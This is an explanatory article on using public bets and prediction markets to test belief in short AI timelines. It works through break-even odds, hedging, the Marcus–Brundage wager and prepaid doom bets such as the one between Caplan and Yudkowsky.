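# Public bets and prediction markets as tests of belief in short AI timelines

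## Bets, odds and the dispute over AI timelines

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people do, though definitions differ. Some researchers, company leaders and forecasters have short timelines, meaning they expect AGI, or something beyond it, within a few years. Skeptics expect it later, and some suspect that short timelines spread through friendships and workplaces in the San Francisco Bay Area more than through evidence. Advocates of public bets and prediction markets propose them as a test of such beliefs because a bettor has to commit to a claim, a date and a sum of money.

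In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the short-timeline view into three claims. The first is that within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and progress will speed up sharply. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world soon after, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams agrees with the direction of the view but doubts the speed and scale. The division matters when turning the view into a bet, because a person can believe the first claim and reject the other two.

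By late 2026, believers in short timelines have a good deal of evidence to cite. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and Williams estimates that it has doubled every three to four months since 2024. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, AI scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

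Skeptics reply that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The two camps can therefore accept the same scores and still disagree about what they imply for messy, real work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) counts this gap between scores and real work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

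### The charge of social reinforcement

Many people with short timelines know one another and work at the same few companies. In *AI techies*, the economics writer Noah Smith describes a subculture of youngish people in and south of San Francisco who cluster around the AI industry and often live in group houses. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, calls the belief in short timelines the "San Francisco Consensus" because, he said in an interview (The Singju Post, *Moonshots 241*), everyone he knows in the city holds it. He shares at least part of that belief. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports that he told a Harvard audience AI would learn on its own within four years.

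In such a setting people can easily count one opinion many times. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes how a person hears similar dates from several acquaintances and treats each as an independent judgment, when all of them may come from the same ten or so people. If five friends say 2029 and all took the date from one researcher, the listener has heard one opinion but feels as sure as if there were five. Groups whose members mostly talk to each other can then converge on a date for no good reason.

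Career choices may make the circle of people who believe in short timelines more insular. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the San Francisco AI scene, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that about half of a friend's doctoral cohort at Berkeley had decided to graduate early and take jobs at AI labs. She attributed much of the flow of talent into the labs to a belief, common in the AI community, that people without a financial stake in frontier AI will have no economic leverage later. People who move for that reason then work alongside others who made the same move. In her newsletter, *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun describes acquaintances "converting" one by one.

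All of this is hard to distinguish from people responding to evidence. A commenter on the post *Enough about AI timelines* observed that explicit timeline models sometimes give later dates than the mood at AI companies and Bay Area house parties. One would expect that gap if the parties influence people beyond the arguments, but also if insiders (people who work at the AI companies or in the research circles around them) know things the modelers don't, as they sometimes do. For example, Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Wiblin thinks the mood about AI has swung somewhat independently of the technology since 2021, but the swing he describes at most length, from gloom in October 2025 to excitement in December, followed the release of a model that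 programmers found they could hand whole projects to.

A belief that spreads socially can still be true. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer took it on trust from someone else. Todd found that almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did over the 18 months to October 2026. Skepticism also spreads socially. In many professions, a distant date for AGI is the respectable answer. The charge that a belief spreads socially is a reason to put little weight on how many people in a room agree, in San Francisco or anywhere else, but it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

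### Odds and the break-even probability

Odds are the ratio between the sums that the two sides of a bet stake. Suppose a skeptic stakes $3 against a believer's $1 that no AI system will reach some milestone by the end of 2028. If she is right she gains $1, and if she is wrong she loses $3. Call her credence in her own claim p, a credence being the probability a person privately gives to something. Her expected gain in dollars is then

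p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3,

which is zero when p is 0.75. With a credence of 80% she expects to gain 20 cents, and with 70% she expects to lose 20 cents. At exactly 75%, the break-even probability, she has no reason either to take the bet or to refuse it. In general, someone who stakes S to win W breaks even at S / (S + W).

The believer stakes $1 to win $3, so he should accept if he thinks the milestone has more than a 25% chance of happening. The bet appeals to both sides only if he puts the chance above 25% and the other person puts it below. Two people who put the chance at 5% and 20% disagree a good deal, but neither should take the believer's side at these odds. They would need odds of about $7 to $1, which lower the break-even probability to 12.5%.

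Stated probabilities can be converted into odds in the same way. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave perhaps a 25% chance of AI research being fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Someone with those probabilities should be indifferent to taking the believer's side of the $3-to-$1 bet over two and a half years, or of an even-money bet over five. These calculations assume that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins and whenever the loser pays, which is somewhat doubtful for bets about AI.

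### Four ways to put a forecast on record

In a private bet, two people agree on a claim, a deadline, the stakes and how to decide who won. The economist Bryan Caplan described on Econlib how he staked $100 against a friend's $50 that Elizabeth Warren would not be elected US president, with the bet off if she did not run. By the formula above, Caplan needed a credence of more than two-thirds that she would lose. The friend conceded after Warren failed to get even the vice-presidential nomination, which took Caplan's public record to 21 wins and no losses. Caplan grants that any single bet mixes insight with luck, but considers a long run of wins almost pure signal. How much such a run shows depends on the odds, since a bettor who took only 95% favorites would win 21 in a row about a third of the time.

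In a prediction market, people trade on an exchange instead of betting against a single opponent. The economist Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, explained the mechanism with a bet on rain. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. Buyers can then trade the coupons separately, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price serves as a temporary consensus that the chance of rain is 32%. Anyone who thinks 32% is too low can buy the rain coupon, which pushes the price up. Some sites use play money, such as Manifold's mana, instead of cash.

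Users of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site scores their forecasts once the answer is known. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Users with unusual views can record them without finding someone to take the other side, but they put their public track record at risk.

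Most talk about AI timelines consists of public predictions with no money at stake, which are the easiest forecasts to make but can still be precise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a median guess that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The leading model could then handle tasks of about five hours at that success rate. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, though with an error range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Although she had bet no money, readers could hold her to the forecast because she had given numbers and a date, and because she later checked it against new results.

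### From the Simon–Ehrlich wager to "idea futures"

The best-known public bet between experts was about metal prices. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, expected population growth to make natural resources scarcer, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them plentiful. Ehrlich, with help from John Harte and John Holdren, picked chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men bet on whether the combined price of the five metals, adjusted for inflation, would rise or fall over the next ten years. The price fell sharply, and Simon won. Textbooks and newspaper columns have retold the story ever since, often as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem.

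The result proves much less than that. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998, buying an equal dollar amount of each metal and tracking the basket's real value for a decade. Ehrlich's side would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. Over 25-year periods, it would have won 59.5%. The decade the two men happened to choose was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best.

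Those 99 periods overlap heavily, so they provide only about ten separate decades of evidence. In an earlier check that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won in five of the century's ten decades and over the century as a whole. A ten-year bet on these metals was probably close to a coin toss, because recessions, cartels and speculation move metal prices and can outweigh any trend in scarcity over a single decade.

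Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a rematch. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered fifteen further wagers, and Simon refused them. Caplan's post *Truth Serum* quotes a later assessment of these wagers, under which Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on fertile cropland per person because population growth between 1994 and 2004 left less land for each person. The winner could therefore depend on the measure chosen as much as on the decade.

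Hanson wanted to make such wagers routine. He wrote *Could Gambling Save Science* as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, and *Social Epistemology* published a later version in 1995. He complained that academics are rewarded for telling a good story and pleasing other insiders, and that being proved right years later does little for someone who has already failed to get tenure. He proposed a market in "idea futures", where anyone could bet on how a scientific controversy would eventually be settled. Journalists and officials would treat the market price as the expert consensus.

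Hanson illustrated his scheme with Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed from 1915 until the 1960s. Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being proved right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to let that number stand or pay to lower it. Judges might not rule for a century, but Wegener or his children could have sold the bets at a profit as the evidence came in.

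The statistics blog Simply Statistics objected in *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) that a market mostly pools opinions, because only an experiment yields new information about a hypothesis and few traders will have run one. Hanson had already answered this with an example in which betting pays for the experiment. An imaginary laboratory spends $300,000 measuring a particle's mass, buys bets before it publishes, and makes $400,000 when the price moves. Pooled opinions can also be useful on their own. Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics opened a market on which psychology findings would fail to replicate, and about seven in ten of the market's predictions were correct, as the blog Marginal Revolution reported in *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015). Unlike questions about AI timelines, those questions could be settled soon, because other researchers were already repeating the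 experiments.

Hanson was thinking about future technology early on. In *Idea Futures*, published in the futurist magazine *Extropy*, he pitched the same scheme to readers who wondered whether cryonics was feasible. He also knew that people can ignore someone who wins bets. His 1990 paper describes Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of the weather, who was winning 80% of about 25 bets a month against a bookmaker while the official British forecasters declined to make even token bets with him. Hanson therefore wanted a new social norm along with the markets, under which people who disputed the going odds should expect others to ask whether they had put up money in proportion to their wealth and "the fuss they are making".

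## What an accepted bet shows about a person's beliefs

Hanson's norm makes sense only if people who put money behind a claim usually believe it. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that they do. Before that year's US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model favored Barack Obama, had offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which hosted Silver's blog, objected that betting was inappropriate for a Times journalist. Tabarrok replied that the paper should require Silver and other pundits to bet on their forecasts.

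Tabarrok argues that people who exaggerate lose money on average if they bet at the odds they have announced, and that people dislike losing money. He concludes that someone willing to bet probably believes what she says, and that a norm of betting would discourage people from saying things they don't believe.

### What exaggeration costs

The claim that exaggeration costs money is simple arithmetic. Suppose a pundit announces that an event is 90% likely but privately puts it at 60%. At his announced odds he stakes $90 to win $10, so his expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90, which is a loss of $30. More generally, if he announces p, privately believes q, and the two sides stake $1 between them, his expected gain is

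q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

An honest bettor, whose p and q are equal, expects to break even. An exaggerator expects to lose in proportion to the exaggeration.

This formula does not include the actual chance of the event. Someone who is sincere but badly wrong also expects to break even, and learns otherwise only when he loses the bet. Willingness to bet can therefore be evidence of sincerity without being much evidence that the claim is true. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected to bets as a form of persuasion on the grounds that, on a controversial question, one person's strong belief in a claim is only weak evidence for it.

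Accepting a bet also puts only a lower limit on a person's credence. A pundit who thinks an event is 97% likely will gladly bet on it at odds that imply 90%. To solve this, Tabarrok suggested that Silver be willing to take either side, with a coin toss deciding which. Silver's model then implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama, and if Silver believed it, he should have been as happy to back Mitt Romney at those odds as to back Obama.

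If a coin toss decided which side of the bet Silver took, his expected gain would be q − p on one side and p − q on the other, so he would break even on average whatever number he had published. The toss would have addressed the newspaper's worry, as Tabarrok understood it, by showing that Silver had no financial interest in an Obama victory. But it would have discouraged a dishonest forecast only through Silver's dislike of risk, since his winnings vary least when the published number is honest. For dishonesty to reduce his expected winnings, Silver would have to let his critic choose the side.

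### Hedges, pride and small stakes

Noah Smith liked the idea of making economists bet on their theories, but in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) he argued that Tabarrok's slogan was not quite true. People tend to judge a bet by itself, but its risk depends on everything else the bettor owns. Someone may take a bet she expects to lose because it pays out when she will most need the money, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

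Suppose an illustrator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take most of her work within three years, and that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it did. Someone offers her a contract for $30 that pays $100 in that case. Her expected payout is only $20, but because she counts each dollar won at double its value, the bet is attractive to her at any credence above about 18%. An observer who inferred from her purchase that she thought the chance was over 30% would be wrong. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to bet against rapid progress instead, because winning that bet would offset some of the loss if the shares fell.

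Smith also pointed out that people bet for fun, ego and publicity, and he showed how little a single bet can reveal by making two that offset each other. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that each opponent thought Smith was a fool for taking the bet, but Smith had arranged the pair so that he could not lose. Tabarrok replied that people can rarely do this, because most bets are on questions that can't be traded on anywhere else. For example, he had once bet Bryan Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and nobody could have hedged that. This reply is weaker for bets about AI timelines, since many of the people who make them own AI shares or work in the industry.

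Sometimes a bet is so badly priced that it casts doubt on whether the bettor holds the belief behind it. The forum post *Should you announce your bets publicly?* discusses a man who in effect agreed to pay $1 million for one bitcoin when the market price was about $30,000, on the grounds that the price would pass $1 million within 90 days. If he had only wanted to profit from that belief, he could have bought about 33 bitcoins with the same money. He probably wanted something other than the winnings, and attention is an obvious candidate.

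Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, went further than Smith. He compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, because their reward is mostly pride, including pride in being the sort of person who bets. A few hundred dollars makes little difference to a professor's finances, so he can make such a bet without being serious. To learn what someone really thinks, Cowen would look at whom they married, what they spend and how they use their time. He also teased Caplan for treating bets with tiny stakes as evidence of people's real beliefs, since Caplan's own theory is that people become more rational as their private stakes rise.

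By Cowen's standard, the Berkeley doctoral students who graduated early to join AI labs made a bigger bet on short timelines than almost any public wager. But the job also pays well if AGI is decades away, so it's hard to infer from their choice when they expect AGI. Tabarrok objected to Cowen's standard on similar grounds, arguing that the world has far more possible futures than there are assets to buy, so a portfolio can reveal only a few coarse beliefs. Caplan made a similar point in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (Bet On It), where he challenged Cowen and Smith to look at a random person's portfolio and infer that person's beliefs.

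Larger stakes discourage exaggeration but make hedging and risk aversion matter more. With $100 at stake, hedging and risk aversion hardly matter, but exaggerating by 30 points for publicity costs only $30. With half a year's salary at stake, the same exaggeration is expensive, but people may also turn down the bet because of the risk. A reader of Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) told Caplan that a person can be very confident in a belief and still dislike the gamble. The right stake also depends on who is betting. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one of the bettors agreed that the size of a stake understates how serious people with low incomes are.

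That wager also shows how quickly a bet can stop matching the bettor's beliefs. He had staked $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash, a bet that breaks even if the chance of a crash is about 17%. He later lowered his estimate to 25% and then to 12.5%. At 12.5% he expected to lose money, but he said he would honor the bet anyway. Anyone who took the open bet as his current opinion would have overestimated his confidence in a crash.

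Tabarrok's strongest reply to Cowen is that even small bets change what people say, because two people can't settle the terms of a bet without making their claims specific. A blogger can express contempt for a position without ever saying what is wrong with it, but to bet against it he has to agree on what would prove him wrong. This benefit has little to do with inferring beliefs. It comes from the negotiation rather than the stake, so objections about hedging and pride don't apply to it.

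### When two people can trade

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo helped create *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress.

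Suppose the two traded a contract that pays $100 if the explosion happens in time and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $35, Kokotajlo should want to buy, because even at a probability of exactly 50% the contract is worth $50 to him, so he expects to gain $15. Erdil should want to sell, because he collects $35 and expects to pay out $20 on average, which also leaves him $15 ahead. At any price between $20 and $50, both expect to gain, although only one of them can actually profit. Changing the price within that range shifts expected gain from one to the other.

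Erdil and Kokotajlo might each hesitate on seeing that the other was keen to bet. A willing opponent is evidence that someone has considered the question and disagrees, perhaps because he knows something. If they gave each other's estimates the same weight as their own, both would move to 35%, and neither would expect to gain by trading at $35. By trading anyway, each would show that he trusted his own judgment more than his opponent's. A person can also sincerely hold a belief but turn down a bet on it because the other side may be better informed. For example, even an outsider with good reasons for doubt would be unwise to bet against a lab employee on what that lab's next model will be able to do.

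Erdil and Kokotajlo would also have to agree on what they were betting on. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, a feedback loop would make far better use of a roughly fixed stock of computing power. That period ends almost a year after the one in Patel's summary. At 10%, his expected gain on the contract would be $25. Kokotajlo's forecast was conditional on nobody substantially slowing the AI companies down. The calculation also assumes that $100 would still be worth having after an intelligence explosion. Both men thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, since either number would call for a serious plan. The bet would therefore measure a real disagreement, but one that affects what they think people should do less than the difference in their probabilities suggests.

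### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-documented wager on short timelines is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier after six years there. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

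1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot and the jokes, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
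6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, again almost unaided.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again almost unaided.
10. Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

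If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need about an 89% chance of being completed for there to be a 91% chance of at least eight being completed. The tasks are far from independent, since a breakthrough on one would probably help with others, but 91% is still a very confident forecast. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Someone who agreed with them would expect to lose about $16,000 by taking his side.

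Marcus's acceptance shows much less about his beliefs, and perhaps almost nothing. The bet favored him if AI had more than a 9% chance of falling short, so even an enthusiast who gave AI an 85% chance of succeeding should have taken his side. Marcus and Brundage later warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

It's less clear how much either man has at risk. Brundage pledged to donate his $20,000 stake and Marcus his $2,000 whoever wins, because they wanted to contribute to public debate rather than make money. The result decides only who picks the charities for the full $22,000.

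Suppose Brundage thinks that a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $400. The ratio is still 10 to 1, so the break-even probability is still 91%, but the penalty for overconfidence is four-fifths smaller. If both men would choose the same charity, the penalty disappears. Neither man's own finances depend on the outcome, and the main thing either can lose is his reputation as a forecaster. Reputation may well matter more to both of them than the money, but it also gives them a reason to bet for publicity.

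Other evidence suggests that Brundage was sincere. *2025 in AI predictions* includes his very rough forecast of something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. He was already expressing this view, and the bet adds an exact threshold and a mild penalty for being wrong.

The terms leave much to the discretion of a panel of judges, whom the two men choose by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, which the bettors suggest means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no one has attempted it. A system may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify, because the bet is meant to test generality.

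Marcus and Brundage have also clarified individual tasks since publication. The biographies and obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality. The bettors softened the proof-translation task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. AI would now have to succeed on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with a limited amount of extra reading. The bettors have not yet said how many pages of extra reading they will allow.

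### The ten tasks in December 2026

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Marcus is a party to the bet, but *2025 in AI predictions*, a less interested source, had reached a similar count at the end of 2025. It judged that AI could perhaps pass the novel-reading task but could not do any four of the ten. That confirmed Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four by then. Traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* had at one point given a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four in 2025.

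After a year of rapid progress, a count of zero requires a strict reading of the terms. The count depends largely on how often a system must succeed. The film, obituary and legal-brief tasks all forbid making things up, and Marcus's main complaint about current AI is that it still does. A model that writes 99 clean briefs and invents a case in the hundredth can write a cogent brief without inventing cases, but can't be trusted to do so. The terms explicitly require reliability only in the novel and coding tasks, so the judges will have to decide how far that requirement applies to the others.

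The hard part of the coding task is making the program bug-free, which few human programmers could promise for 10,000 lines. Length is not the obstacle, since programmers have handed whole projects to AI models since late 2025. Even Erdil, a relative skeptic, told Patel that he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online store for PC games, by next year. That would be before Brundage's deadline, but the video game task requires learning a game within hours, which is harder than beating it eventually.

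Forecasters have expected AI to manage the easier tasks eventually. On Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, they gave AI a 99% chance of doing so before 2030, the same chance for films, and 90% for translating proofs. These estimates extend two years past the bet's deadline. They are compatible with the site's 17% chance of Brundage winning because he needs AI to complete eight tasks, including some of the hardest.

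Proof translation is the most promising of those. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says the speed of AI's recent progress in mathematics changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. In August 2026, Litt conceded a separate bet about AI's mathematical ability, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Translating someone else's proof is a different skill from finding a new one, but both are well suited to AI because a computer can check the results.

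Suppose, generously, that the judges grant Brundage proof translation and all six of the tasks that come before the Pulitzer-caliber books. He then has seven tasks and needs one more from the remaining three, which are a prize-worthy pair of books, a prize-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI fails at one of the easier tasks, he needs two of those three. Judging the books and screenplays is a matter of taste. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be the closest anyone has come to the Nobel-caliber discovery, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so the judges would have to decide whether the human involvement was small enough and whether proving a famous conjecture shifts a paradigm.

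Brundage could therefore lose after being right about most of what he expected. If AI can do seven of the tasks at the end of 2027, Marcus wins just as he would if it could do none, although seven would be a remarkable rise from the approximately zero he counted sixteen months earlier. Marcus also counted what AI "has solved", while the judges will assess what it could feasibly do. He still looks likely to win, because the last task Brundage needs is so demanding, but his count is probably too low by the standard they agreed on.

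### Offers that Elon Musk did not answer

Marcus has also tried several times to bet with Elon Musk. When Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered a wager, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggested placing it on the website Long Bets. Marcus says in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that neither of them got a reply. In Fortune that June, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) publicized an offer of $500,000. They wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were little more than hunches.

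In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the sum to $10 million. Musk's representatives did not respond when The Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. *2025 in AI predictions* rated the prediction "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to score. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him another $1 million and again got no response.

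Caplan wrote on Econlib that he used to think people who bet were fools, and now thinks that people who don't are "knaves". He later wrote there that someone who refuses to bet at all knows, deep down, that he doesn't know what he is talking about. Another Econlib writer called this sort of challenge childish taunting, like boys telling a friend that he must be scared because he won't pull a girl's ponytail. The friend may just be polite. But refusing every bet, which is the case Caplan describes, is better evidence of doubt than ignoring one challenger.

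Prominent people also have practical reasons to ignore challenges. Dourado noted in *Some points on betting* that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as he did, and that answering every challenge at that scale would be exhausting. Musk has far more followers than Cowen, and he is so rich that $1 million gives him little incentive to bet. If he gave his 2024 guess a 55% chance, an even-money bet for that amount would have won him $100,000 on average, and accepting would have given a critic a great deal of publicity.

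Marcus conceded part of this at the time. "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either," he wrote, explaining that he could win by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk had chosen to make a claim that strong, and his silence may mean that he didn't intend it literally. But his silence is just as consistent with a sincere belief in something slightly weaker, for example that AI would beat the best humans at nearly everything.

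Musk's silence was also expected. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and it put the chance that he wouldn't at 93%. An expected event can't change a reasonable person's mind very much. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that Musk was sincere and a 93% chance that he would refuse. Even if Musk would have accepted only if he was sincere, his refusal could lower the 50% only to about 46%, since (0.50 − 0.07) / 0.93 is about 0.46. If he had accepted, the same person could have become almost certain that he was sincere. Further refusals add little evidence if Musk ignores such offers.

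A norm that shames people who refuse to bet also has a drawback. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, Caplan quotes Cowen's fear that it would become "a tax upon ideas". He replies that the norm penalizes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. This seems to fairly describe what Marcus objects to in Musk, who has kept making similar predictions with later dates. But Musk stated those dates in public, so a reader can hold them against him without a bet.

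Marcus's offers show that he doubts extreme claims, which he had already said. The even-money offers required him to be only slightly more than 50% sure of winning, and his bet with Brundage gave him odds good enough that many believers in short timelines would have taken his side. None of these wagers shows how likely he thinks it is that AI will do, say, five of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He could show that by naming odds on five tasks and letting Brundage choose which side to take.

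## Betting when the predicted event could make money worthless

When a bet on five of Marcus's tasks paid out, both men would still have uses for money. But many people who worry about AI expect a future in which money would be useless. Some think that AI smarter than people will kill everyone, and others think it will make people so rich that a few thousand dollars won't matter. An ordinary bet is of little use to either group, because they would collect their winnings just when money had lost its value.

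Suppose a skeptic offers an even-money bet of $100 to someone who is 90% sure that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. If the believer is wrong, he loses $100, and if he is right, nobody will be left to pay him. The break-even probability is still S / (S + W) if S is his stake and W is what the winnings are worth to him. Here W is zero, so the break-even probability is 100%. He should turn down the bet at any odds, and nobody can infer from his refusal how worried he is.

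Abundance causes a milder version of the same problem. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that the world has met at least one of the listed conditions, such as real gross world product reaching four times a set benchmark. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. On that assumption, if Karnofsky's own spending had also quadrupled, the $5,000 would be worth about as much to him as $1,250 is today.

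### Paying the pessimist first

A prepaid bet solves this problem. As Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, so the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe. If people are still alive at the deadline, the pessimist repays the money with a premium. If they aren't, the optimist isn't repaid, but he would have no use for the money.

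Call the pessimist's credence that the world will end before the deadline p. He receives X now and owes 2X after t years if the world survives, adjusted for inflation. His expected repayment is 2X(1 − p). To weigh that against money in hand, he needs to know what X today is worth at the deadline. If money earns a return of r a year above inflation, the answer is X(1 + r)^t. The bet is good for him when he expects to repay less than that. X cancels, which leaves

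2(1 − p) < (1 + r)^t, or p > 1 − (1 + r)^t / 2.

With a 5% return and a term of 3.67 years, (1 + r)^t is about 1.20, so p must exceed about 40%. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 50% expects to repay an average of X for money he values at 1.20X. One who puts it at 20% expects to repay an average of 1.6X and should refuse.

The optimist gives up money that would have grown to 1.20X and hopes to collect 2X, so he needs at least a 60% chance of collecting. He won't collect if the world ends or the pessimist doesn't pay.

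The condition for the pessimist assumes that he spends the money before the predicted event or gives it to a cause he cares about. If he instead invests it at 5% and waits, he can't come out ahead, however likely he thinks the event is. He will have 1.20X and owe 2X if the world survives, and he will die with the money unspent if it doesn't.

### The wagers and their terms

Caplan made his first bet of this kind in January 2017, when he announced that he had sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out terms that make the result easy to judge. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins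 if a person in control of an AI ends the world on purpose. Nobody may dispute the result by arguing that the world is a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone.

Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would stay below that. We can therefore infer little from the bet about how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is. If he could earn 5% on his money, the bet was worth taking as long as the probability he gave doom was above about 6%, but that threshold rises to about 35% if he could earn only 2%.

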